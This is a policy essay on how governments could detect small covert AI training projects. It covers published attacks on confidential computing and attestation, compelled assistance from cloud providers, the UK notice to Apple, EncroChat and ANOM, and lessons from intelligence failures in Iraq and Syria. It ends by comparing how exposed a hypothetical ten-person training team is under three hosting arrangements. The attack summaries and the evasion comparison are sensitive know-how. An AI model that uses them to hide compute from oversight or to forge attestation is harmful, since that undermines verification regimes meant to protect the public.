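In 2025 the Belgian university KU Leuven announced that its researchers had used a module costing less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from protected servers. The attack worked on servers with an older type of memory.

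Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended such attacks to current servers with equipment that cost under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They watched the encrypted data moving between the processor and its memory. Because the processor encrypts the same data in the same way each time, they could recognise repeated values and work out the secret key that an Intel server uses for its attestation reports. With that key they could forge reports, and they passed Nvidia's check while running work with no protection. A customer who checked the report properly could still have sent a model to an unprotected machine.

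*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that an attacker can install in one brief visit. The rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel servers in their default setting, the researchers switched a customer's protected machine into a debugging mode and copied its memory in readable form, while its attestation report stayed unchanged. A stronger Intel setting prevents this, but an attacker can still use the device to forge the attestation report for a machine they run.

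These attacks target the server's main processor and memory, not the AI chip. They don't need to attack the chip, because the confidential virtual machine holds the code and data before passing them to the chip and fully controls the chip's settings.

Some attacks do not require physical access. *Mior* (2026) showed that an operator's software alone could read and change the memory of protected machines on AMD processors, or forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* recovered data from protected AMD machines by another method. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with updates. Physical attacks are harder to fix because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. Intel (2025) and AMD both exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise.

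Attestation also shows what code a machine is running but not where the machine is (Rezabek, 2026). SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness found by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. After a customer has verified a genuine machine, an attacker can divert the customer's connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Engineers are now working on proofs that a machine is in a known company's data centre. These should help against a stranger with a rigged server, but not against the company itself acting under a government order.

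These weaknesses also affect treaty verification. Baker and colleagues list confidential computing among the chip features that could let a developer prove what it ran without revealing its code, though they warn of severe security problems. A small team that owns its server has the physical access these attacks require, so it might be able to forge the proof.

### What a provider could be ordered to do

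Suppose a five-person team trains in confidential mode on rented chips, and investigators serve a warrant for its files. The provider could copy what it holds and hand over billing records, traffic volumes and encrypted disks. To get more, it would have to attack its own customer, for example by fitting a device to the server or moving the team's next session to a machine with a forged attestation report. The provider can do either far more easily than an outside intruder, because it owns the building and chooses which machine each customer gets. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legal compulsion among the ways an attacker might obtain physical access.

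*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, argues that a government could use a national security letter to get everything through the provider's legal team. This is an overstatement, because obtaining content requires something like a warrant or a Section 702 directive. The post also speculates that Intel and AMD keep master keys for their processors, which a government could demand.

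It is unsettled whether a US order can require a company to weaken its own encryption. A Section 702 directive obliges a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, but the provision does not mention decryption. In 2017 the government told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not need the surveillance court's approval before asking a company for this kind of technical help, and that it had not so far asked the court to force a company to weaken its encryption. A company could argue that assistance covers handing over what it can already access, but not rebuilding its product.

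The best-known American dispute over whether a court can force a company to help investigators get past its security was never settled. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after another company unlocked the phone. A judge in New York had rejected a similar request in a drug case. Fitting a device to one server is a much smaller demand than writing a new version of an operating system, so a court might be more willing to order it.

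The greater obstacle may be commercial. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the purpose of confidential computing is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". In her view, one whistleblower could destroy a provider's business. A provider would therefore fight hard against an order to disclose customer data, and a government would probably save such an order for a very important target. To spy on a five-person team, a government would usually find it easier to hack the laptop a researcher uses to log in.

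### The British notice to Apple

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself or had someone else apply on its behalf. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. Investigators still need separate legal authority, usually a warrant, to obtain any particular person's data.

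In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple a notice concerning encrypted iCloud data. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British customers that month. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature, since it holds the keys again without it.

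Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court for complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal disclosed who was suing and over which power. The American government pressed Britain to back down, and that August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door". The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, describes the new demand as limited to British users.

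The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two American lawmakers, Senator Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson, told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Vice President and the Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

On 19 November 2026, the tribunal's three judges confirmed that Apple had received the notice, rejecting the government's argument that doing so would damage national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind newspaper reports, and that hostile states and criminals would therefore learn little from confirmation. They agreed that the notice's contents should stay secret for now.

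The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice intrudes on privacy more than its aim requires. A full hearing had been planned for December, but the parties now expect it in the first half of 2027. Until then, new customers in Britain cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, which is available elsewhere.

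If a team in Manchester kept its notes in iCloud, Apple could therefore decrypt them under a warrant. The team could avoid this by encrypting the notes with its own software before uploading them, because the power covers only protection that the company applied or arranged. No published ruling settles whether the power covers confidential computing. A cloud company could argue that the customer chose the encryption and the chipmaker supplied it, and the Home Office could answer that the company sells it as part of its service.

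### The arguments over weakening encryption

A British government spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to let police search a criminal's home, car or parcels, and said elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions. On this view, the notice creates no new power to read anyone's data, since Apple helped investigators for years before it offered the stronger setting.

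The main objection is that a company cannot build a way in that only the right people can use. In 2024, American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and reached systems they use to carry out wiretap orders. Apple says it has never built a back door or master key and never will. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* calls the British powers "dangerous, disproportionate and intrusive". Critics add that a company that gives in to Britain will find it harder to refuse China, whose law already requires internet companies to help with decryption in terrorism cases.

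People also disagree about whether the power would catch anyone who matters. In a 2018 essay, two GCHQ officials argued that criminals would not simply switch services after learning that one allowed access. They may be right about most criminals, who use whatever their contacts use. The argument is weaker for a team of five AI researchers, who can install free encryption software in minutes and all switch at once. Forcing large companies to weaken their encryption would therefore expose millions of ordinary users while doing little to reveal the teams most determined to hide.

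### EncroChat and ANOM

In two well-known cases, police read encrypted messages on a large scale by taking control of the phones or the service, without breaking the encryption.

EncroChat sold modified phones for encrypted messaging, at about £1,500 for six months in Britain. French police found its servers in northern France. In April 2020, working with Dutch police, they used the company's system to send a hidden program to the phones. The program copied stored data first and then new messages, which investigators could read because the phones had already decrypted them. EncroChat discovered the intrusion in June and told its customers to throw their phones away. Europol, the EU's police agency, later counted about 115 million conversations among more than 60,000 users, and more than 6,500 arrests by June 2023. Figures cited by a German court suggest that the program reached about half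 of the registered phones, in 122 countries.

Defence lawyers challenged the evidence in several countries and mostly lost. British law generally bars prosecutors from using intercepted messages in court, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the police had copied these messages from the phones' storage, not while they were in transit. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal upheld the National Crime Agency's warrant in 2023. Germany's highest criminal court allowed the evidence in serious cases. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that prosecutors may ask another member state for evidence its police already hold, without a judge's order if national law would not require one in a similar domestic case. It also ruled that a court must disregard evidence likely to be decisive if the defendant has had no effective chance to comment on it. This matters because France kept the details of its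 method secret.

In the ANOM operation, the FBI ran the service itself. After police shut down an earlier company, Phantom Secure, in 2018, a developer who was building a replacement agreed to work for the bureau. ANOM phones secretly sent investigators a copy of every message. Criminals sold the phones to one another, and more than 12,000 reached over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries. Investigators collected 27 million messages before they announced the operation and more than 800 arrests in June 2021.

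American law shaped how the FBI ran ANOM. A server in another country collected the messages under a court order there, and that country's authorities passed them to the FBI under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The FBI excluded phones in the United States, and Australian police checked messages from those phones for threats to life. In Australia, defendants argued that the police had intercepted their messages without the right warrants. Parliament passed a law in 2024 confirming that the police had not intercepted them, and the High Court upheld the law in October 2025. Germany's highest criminal court had accepted ANOM messages as evidence of serious crimes in January 2025.

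The EncroChat and ANOM operations both depended on a service whose customers were mostly criminals, so police could justify collecting from all of them. A small AI team can use Signal and ordinary laptops. To copy the EncroChat method, an agency would have to send its program to many millions of people, nearly all of them innocent, through app stores that Apple and Google control. Courts would probably find that disproportionate, and security researchers would probably notice it. The courts that accepted evidence from the two operations were also dealing mainly with drug trafficking and violence, whereas training a model is generally not a crime.

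An agency would therefore have to return to hacking the devices of people it had already identified. ANOM would become a closer model if governments banned small-scale AI training and a black market in computing appeared. An agency could then secretly run a cloud company that promised not to ask its customers questions. At present, a team that wants privacy can legally rent chips from an ordinary provider or buy its own, so it has no reason to use such a company.

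## Checking what the evidence means

Before a government acts on an intercepted message or a copied file, analysts have to decide whether it is genuine, what the writer meant and whether the writer was right. Scher uses past searches for secret weapons programmes as a model for finding hidden AI projects, citing a British review from 2004. In those searches, agencies missed a large programme in Iraq, later reported an Iraqi programme that no longer existed, and found a secret reactor in Syria.

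### From raw material to a finding

Analysts first ask whether an intercepted speaker expected others to be listening, whether the translation is right, and how an informant could know what he claims to know. They then compare the item with all their other evidence.

Two reports that agree may count as only one piece of evidence, because both may rest on the same observation or source. If an informant says that a factory has started work and a satellite photograph shows lorries outside, the informant may have inferred this from seeing the lorries. A bank, a chip dealer and a landlord may all hold the same false description of an AI team's business because the team gave it to all three.

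A made-up example shows how much independence matters. Suppose one in every 1,000 firms on an agency's list is hiding a project, and some sign, such as buying chips through a front company, is 20 times as common among hidden projects as among the other firms. A firm with this sign has about a 2% chance of being a hidden project. A second sign of the same strength raises the chance to 29%, and a third to 89%, but only if the signs are independent. If the second sign is the same information reaching the agency by another route, the chance stays at 2%.

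Analysts also have to test rival explanations. Evidence that fits one explanation is weak support for it if it fits the others equally well, so analysts look for facts that an explanation cannot account for. A single fact is sometimes enough to reject one. For example, a genuine photograph of missiles on launchers shows that an army has missiles, however many informants say it has none.

The agency then states its confidence in the judgement, usually as high, moderate or low, based on how much evidence supports it. Analysts may think something very likely but still report low confidence because they have little evidence for it.

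### Iraq before 1991

In November 1990 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb recounts this in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

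The commission credits people and documents, not intercepts, with uncovering the programme. Defectors described it, and in 1991 international inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted part of what it had done. Fuller disclosure came only in 1995, when Hussein Kamil, the official who had organised the concealment, defected and the inspectors obtained a large store of documents.

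In 1990, the analysts mistakenly treated the absence of evidence as a sign that there was little to find. An agency that searched for small AI projects and found none could easily make the same mistake, since such projects leave much less to detect.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

That surprise shaped how analysts read the next set of evidence. In October 2002 the US agencies wrongly reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones. According to *Case Study*, a reasonable suspicion had become a presumption, and analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

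The commission found "virtually no useful signals intelligence" on Iraq, which had been a top priority for years. Iraq's security practices were good, and technical barriers made the important communications hard to reach. In 2000 a government study recommended that the NSA collect signals from one particular source to see whether Iraq was using it for weapons work. The NSA did not pursue this vigorously and discovered only in late 2002 that Iraq was communicating that way. Intercepts revealed some purchases, but most were of goods that also had civilian uses.

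The most damaging purchase was of high-strength aluminium tubes, which agencies learned about in 2001. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets. They had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's rocket analysts, whose view strengthened the CIA's confidence, had not looked up the specifications of the Iraqi rockets or of similar American ones. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story, so nothing Iraq said could count against the centrifuge theory.

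In another case, analysts had an accurate intercept but misunderstood it. The United States intercepted two Republican Guard commanders discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Secretary of State Colin Powell cited the intercept to the United Nations in February 2003 as an example of Iraqi bad faith, according to the NZ Herald. But the regime was trying to make sure it complied with UN resolutions, according to a later study quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy. The study also mentions an order to search around a military camp and make sure that no chemical containers remained. It was written by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who had been the main writers of a US military study of Iraq's side of the war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*.

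A message telling an AI team to delete its training code before inspectors arrive could mean that the team is hiding banned work, or that a manager is clearing out material that a new law has made illegal to keep.

People can also be sincerely wrong. Probably only six or seven senior Iraqi officials knew that Saddam Hussein had halted the programmes, and many commanders apparently believed that Iraq still had chemical weapons, so even a perfect tap on their telephones would have recorded honest mistakes. This is less of a danger with a five-person AI team, whose members probably all know what they are building, though they may well overestimate what it can do.

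Increased collection can create a false pattern. Between 2001 and 2002, US agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown and mistook some of what the extra images showed for increased activity. Similarly, an agency that starts to watch an AI team more closely will see more meetings, purchases and late nights, even if the team is no busier.

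British officials also made mistakes. In September 2002 the government published a claim that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Officials believed the underlying report referred to battlefield munitions but did not say so, and some newspapers took the claim to cover long-range missiles. After the war, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service came to doubt one of the people who had passed the report on.

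### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. US officials set out their evidence the following April in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). From 2001 they had information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. By 2003 they judged the contacts to be probably nuclear-related, because of who was involved. In 2005 they received signs of a joint project in one region, searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

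The building's exterior did not show what it was for. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof that hid its shape, and satellite images showed no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system. In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and around the building during construction. The photographs showed parts of a reactor, and analysts checked that they were of the right place by matching windows, doors and a ventilation duct to the satellite images.

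The officials would not say how they had acquired the photographs. The New Yorker (2012) reported that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, took evidence of the site from a Syrian official's computer. Graham Cluley's *Mossad hacked Syrian laptop before bombing nuclear facility* quotes the German magazine Der Spiegel, which described hundreds of photographs and a program that agents installed on a laptop in a London hotel. But Code and Dagger's *4 Highlights from Israel's Secret Operation in Syria* places the theft in Vienna and mentions nearly three dozen photographs. It also notes that Israeli officials apparently would not confirm the theft. The accounts agree that the computer belonged to a Syrian official, but perhaps only because they share an anonymous source. There is better evidence for the photographs themselves, because analysts could match them to the building.

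Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, briefed the White House about the reactor in April 2007, according to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, later confirmed that a foreign partner's report had first identified the building as a reactor. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) quotes him as saying that imagery, signals and human sources all informed the analysis. He did not say which of the early clues came from intercepts.

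Hayden's analysts listed what was inconsistent with each explanation. They considered a conventional power station and a water treatment plant, and they also tested whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use. The officials who briefed reporters gave separate levels of confidence for each conclusion:

| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
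| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade | High | Many reports of visits, purchases and contacts |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards | Similar design to a North Korean reactor, and a suspected cargo delivery |
| Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons | Low | No other plausible use, but no direct evidence of weapons work |

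The officials believed all four statements, but they gave the last one low confidence because they had found neither weapons design work nor a nearby plant to extract the plutonium. This was more candid than the Iraq assessment, which based one uncertain judgement on another without carrying over the doubts.

Hayden was describing his own agency's success, which made Jeffrey Lewis, the blog's founder, suspicious of his account. Lewis also thought much of the evidence of North Korean help was inferential, since the North Korean reactor was largely a copy of earlier designs. Hayden claimed that his analysts would soon have recognised the reactor even without the partner's report, because Syria laid large cooling pipes to the river that spring.

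### How an AI team differs from a weapons programme

The table compares these weapons programmes with a five-person AI team that uses a few chips.

| | Weapons programme | Five-person AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Uranium, reactor parts and special metals | Chips and text that thousands of lawful firms also use |
| Site | A reactor or enrichment plant with visible supporting works | One room |
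| People | Officials, engineers and foreign suppliers | Five people and their AI tools |
| Time to find it | About six years at Al Kibar | Possibly weeks or months |
| Evidence of purpose | Mostly inferred from design | Notes, training data and the model itself |

Engineers could settle the argument over what Iraq's aluminum tubes were for by comparing them with known rockets and centrifuges. Inspecting a chip reveals even less about its purpose, because the same H100 can train any kind of model.

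The speed of AI work may matter even more. At Al Kibar, the agencies could spend years locating the site from vague clues and then determining what it was. A small AI team might finish a training run in about a week, and the model might already have been copied to someone else's computer by the time analysts had tested rival explanations.

A closer precedent may be the private network of A. Q. Khan, who had directed Pakistan's nuclear programme and sold centrifuge technology to Libya and other countries. British intelligence mapped the network over several years, identifying its suppliers, banks, shipping companies and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Italy. Khan ran a private business, as an AI team might, but he had to manufacture heavy goods and ship them across borders through many intermediaries, while a team that has already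 bought its chips has nothing more to ship.

Analysts may learn exactly what an AI team is trying to achieve from its experiment notes, whereas photographs of Syria's reactor could not show what the plutonium was for. An agency that copied the model could also run it to test its abilities, but these might not reveal the team's intent, because a model that can attack computer networks might belong to a security company.

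### What officials have said about foreign AI training

The best-known public allegations about foreign AI training concern large companies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of breaking US export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

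US officials have also alleged that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. A month before the accusation against Moonshot, Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House had held back from adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with China. Because the reason was diplomatic, that decision is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence.

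Officials published no technical evidence that either company used the chips, so outsiders could not tell whether the claims came from intercepts, sales records or informants. The US government also had an interest in showing that Chinese companies were evading its rules. Kratsios sensibly separated the two parts of the claim, stating the access to chips as fact and the training as likely.

Stronger public evidence came in November from the models themselves. A model's training starts from random values, and traces of these can survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how Will DePue recovered such traces from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Traces from six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched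 Blackwell chips, while those from the same companies' earlier models matched Nvidia's previous generation. DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for one DeepSeek model and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The traces in the models independently corroborate part of the allegation, because they do not depend on anything the government collected. DePue says that the traces show how the companies created the starting values, and that they support but do not prove the conclusion that the companies trained the models on Blackwell chips. The traces also do not show whether the chips were in Thailand or how the companies obtained them.

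The method works on these companies because they publish their models, which a hidden team would not do. An agency that had secretly copied a team's model might still use the method to learn which generation of chip to look for in dealers' records.

Moonshot and DeepSeek were already known to exist, and the dispute was over which chips they used. There is no publicly known case of an intelligence agency finding a small hidden AI project. The lack of known cases is weak evidence about what agencies can do, since they would probably keep a success secret and have had little reason to look because such projects aren't banned.

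### The argument for human sources

Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human informants more valuable. He is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, and his article appeared in March in the agency's journal, Studies in Intelligence. He expects AI to make interception and satellite analysis cheaper for everyone, so these methods will give any one country less of an advantage. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models made some gamblers rich but stopped giving an edge once every serious gambler had them.

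He also expects AI to fill the channels that agencies monitor with false material. If a country generated ten convincing fakes for every important phone call it made, an agency could record them all without knowing which to believe, but an informant might know which calls were real. Mulligan adds that some information, such as files on computers with no internet connection, may be available only through people.

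The fake calls are better suited to a government with secrets in many places than to a hidden AI team. A team of five would attract attention by generating thousands of messages, and would be safer staying silent. It could more plausibly leave a few false documents for an intruder to find, such as notes describing a harmless medical project. An agency would then want to hear from someone who had been present at the team's discussions.

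Human sources can mislead too. Nearly all the American information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Other informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but officers tended to dismiss them as part of a deception. Mulligan acknowledges that AI will make fabrication easier, since a dishonest informant can use a language model to produce plausible reports and photographs. He suggests using AI to check informants, for example by watching whether they work where they claim to.

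Recruiting someone inside a small team is difficult because the agency must already know that the team exists. Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, and that some may care more about its dangers than about competition between countries. Such people might approach the authorities on their own. Scher suggests encouraging this with anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10–30% of the money it collects in a case and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

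Such an offer could expose a project that no interceptor had reason to suspect, but only if someone accepts it. Mulligan concedes that human intelligence will be worth less overall as fewer people have access to important information, and a researcher who works alone has no colleague to accept the offer.

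## One hypothetical project under three hosting arrangements

Suppose ten people spend 90 days training one language model on 64 H100s. They have private money, no tie to any government and no criminal plans. Like most start-ups, they use commercial email, a code-hosting site and an AI assistant, but they tell nobody outside the team what they are building. How much this work exposes them to intelligence collection can depend on where their machines are and which government is looking.

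### The arithmetic

Sixty-four chips running day and night for 90 days use 138,240 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for late November. The team would pay about $408,000 at the November price, and about $380,000 to $490,000 across the three prices.

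The team probably could not rent the chips online with just a credit card. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a fixed contract as sold out from February to April 2026, and its contract prices assume that customers who commit for three months or more pay a quarter in advance. On those terms, the team would pay about $100,000 before it started.

Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so buying 64 would cost about $2 million, or about 440 days of rent at the November price. A team that needs the chips for only 90 days therefore has a strong reason to rent. A team that buys them probably plans more work, has found cheap second-hand chips, or is paying for privacy.

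At about 1 kW per chip, the machines would draw 64 kW, and cooling might bring the total to roughly 80 kW, less than the smallest site Koopmanschap and Barten examined.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed and the team achieves 35% of that, the run takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. It would pass the draft treaty's approval limit of 10²² on the sixth day and finish at about a sixth of the level the treaty bans. Scher and colleagues assume, more optimistically, that the chips calculate in 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and reach half of their top speed. That would bring the total to 4.9 × 10²³, still below the ban.

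The treaty has a stricter limit for anyone who starts from an existing model. It bans more than 10²³ operations of further training on a model made before the treaty took effect, so a team that started with a downloaded model would break the law after about 52 days. A team that started from nothing would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. In either case, 64 chips are four times the number anyone may keep outside a declared facility.

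Governments following the treaty's timetable might still miss the team. Article V gives them 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix, clusters of 100 chips are expected to be on the register by day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. A run that began on the day the treaty took effect could finish before then.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 17 times the team's total. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a team this size could train a model about as capable by mid-2027, roughly two and a half years later.

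### Renting from a US cloud company

The first trace is the rental contract, which exists before training starts. The cloud company knows who pays and how many chips they rent, and a salesperson has probably talked to someone on the team.

With 64 chips, the bill alone is nearly enough to show whether the customer passed 10²² operations, though it was not enough for the eight-chip customer described earlier. At full speed, 64 chips would perform 4.9 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, so they would stay under the limit only if they averaged no more than 2% of top speed. But the limit applies to each training run, while the bill covers all of the customer's computing. A firm that used the same chips to run a chatbot for its own customers would get an identical bill.

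The US government would use a subpoena to get an American team's billing details and a warrant to get its files. If the team were foreigners abroad, it would use a Section 702 directive to get these records.

If the team encrypts its stored files and holds the keys, the company can't read them. Confidential computing would also hide the code and data while the chips work on them. At the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured, it would add about ten days and $45,000 in rent, which a team with this budget could afford. The company would still have the payer's details, the log-in records, the chip-hours and the power readings.

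### Servers in a colocation centre

If the team buys eight servers with eight chips each and houses them in a colocation centre, the first trace is the dealer's record of the sale, which includes the buyer's name and the delivery address.

A team that borrows the $2 million may leave a second record, because lenders often register a claim on expensive equipment. In November, EconoTimes reported that documents filed in China for a $14 million loan tied a Shanghai site to the collateral, a rack of Nvidia GB300 chips that Chinese companies may not buy.

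The colocation company knows that the customer has eight servers and uses about the same power at night as by day, and it can see the volume of traffic. With 1.7 × 10²³ operations, the team could train a model of 7 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 17 terabytes of text. Downloading that text would take a day and a half on a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

In a criminal case, American investigators could subpoena both companies. If the team were foreign and abroad, a Section 702 directive might also apply to the colocation company.

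Encryption hides more here than in the cloud because the company does not run the machines and has no readings from the chips or copy of the files. But its staff can reach the cables, and an agency with a court order might be able to attach a power probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, though their test covered one chip, not eight servers.

### Servers in an office

The first trace is again the dealer's record. The next comes from the work needed on the building. 64 kW of computers give off as much heat as about thirty domestic fan heaters, and a ten-person office probably has neither the cooling nor the electricity supply for them. The team would have to bring in an electrician and an air-conditioning firm, and might need the landlord's consent and a larger connection from the electricity company.

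Such a load would not stand out in a search of everyone's electricity records, because that much demand is ordinary in a city. An agency that already had the address could spot it, because the office's demand would jump from a few kilowatts to 80 and stay there every night for three months.

An order to a provider yields only what the team keeps in its email and AI assistant accounts. Encryption hides the contents of the internet traffic, and a disconnected server would produce no traffic. An intelligence agency could still learn about the project from the sale, the electricity record and the ten people who know about it.

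Once police have the address and a warrant, a project hosted in an office may be the easiest of the three to investigate, because the machines, notes and people are all in one place. In the other two arrangements, investigators would have to coordinate a raid on the team with an order to a company.

### The same team in Brazil, the United States and China

Changing where the ten people live alters the result more than changing where they keep their machines.

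Suppose the team members are Brazilians in São Paulo. Executive Order 12333 would let US agencies hack their laptops or intercept their traffic without a judge's approval. A Section 702 directive to their American cloud company is less likely, because the team fits none of the known certifications. If the team moved its machines to a Brazilian colocation centre, US agencies could no longer send the host a directive and would have to break in or ask Brazil for help.

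A team in Chengdu would probably interest US agencies more. They might suspect that the state was behind the team, and evidence of that would bring it under the certification on foreign governments. If the team owned its H100s, somebody had probably smuggled them, so American prosecutors would have an offence to investigate, at least by the seller. But Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the low end would supply more than 1,500 teams of this size, so an investigator who followed a smuggling ring would mostly find other buyers.

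The three arrangements expose the Chengdu team to the Chinese government in nearly the reverse order. The American cloud, which exposes the team most to Washington, exposes it least to Beijing. Chinese officers could question the members and open their laptops, but the government could not order an American cloud company to hand over the team's files. If the team used a Chinese colocation company, the government could inspect the servers, enter the office and require the company to help, all without evidence of a crime.

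A team of US citizens in Denver is close to all the relevant American companies but has the most legal protection from its own government. With no suspected crime and no foreign power involved, the FBI has no order to serve. The cloud company generally may not volunteer the team's records either, and customers can sue a provider that discloses them improperly, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A chip dealer or landlord faces no such general ban and may answer an agent's questions, so owning servers in Denver reveals slightly more than renting them.

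Chinese agencies targeting the Denver or São Paulo team would have to hack it, unless it used a Chinese company's chatbot or cloud. Hacking it would break American or Brazilian law, but Chinese law gives the team no comparable protection. The Chinese government could therefore read the Denver team's notes when the FBI lawfully could not.

The table compares the three arrangements and ranks the cases from 1 (most exposed) to 11 by how much a government could learn under its own law once it had some reason to look. Equal numbers mark ties.

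| | Rented from a US cloud | Own servers in a colocation centre | Own servers in an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trace, and who holds it | Rental contract; cloud company | Server sale; dealer | Server sale; dealer |
| What encryption hides | Stored files and, in confidential mode, running code | Disks and the content of traffic | Disks and the content of traffic |
| What remains | Payer, log-ins, chip-hours, power readings | Sale, hosting contract, power and traffic volumes | Sale, electricity record, traffic volumes if connected |
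| Chinese agencies, team in Chengdu | 3: laptops and staff, but not the cloud company | 1: host must help, and officers can inspect | 2: officers can enter, but no host keeps records |
| US agencies, team in Chengdu | 4: directive if there is a state link, otherwise hacking | 6: hacking or interception | 7: the same, if the machines are connected |
| US agencies, team in São Paulo | 5: hacking; directive unlikely | 6: hacking or interception | 7: the same, if the machines are connected |
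| Chinese agencies, team in São Paulo or Denver | 8: hacking only | 8: hacking only | 9: hacking, if the machines are connected |
| US agencies, team in Denver | 11: no order available, and company may not volunteer records | 10: dealer may talk | 10: dealer and landlord may talk |

US agencies rank above Chinese ones on the São Paulo team because American export records may show the chip sale and American companies probably run the team's email and AI assistant.

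The ranking depends most on the assumption that training a model is legal. If Congress made unapproved training above 10²² operations a crime, the Denver team would move from the bottom to near the top. Cloud hosting would then be the most exposed of the three arrangements in Denver, because the bill for a project this size would be strong evidence of the crime by itself.

It also assumes that the agency already has a reason to look. Without a lead, the cases differ much less, because 64 chips is an ordinary order for a cloud company and eight servers is an ordinary sale for a dealer.

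Finally, the ranking takes for granted that agencies obey their own law and think the team worth the effort.

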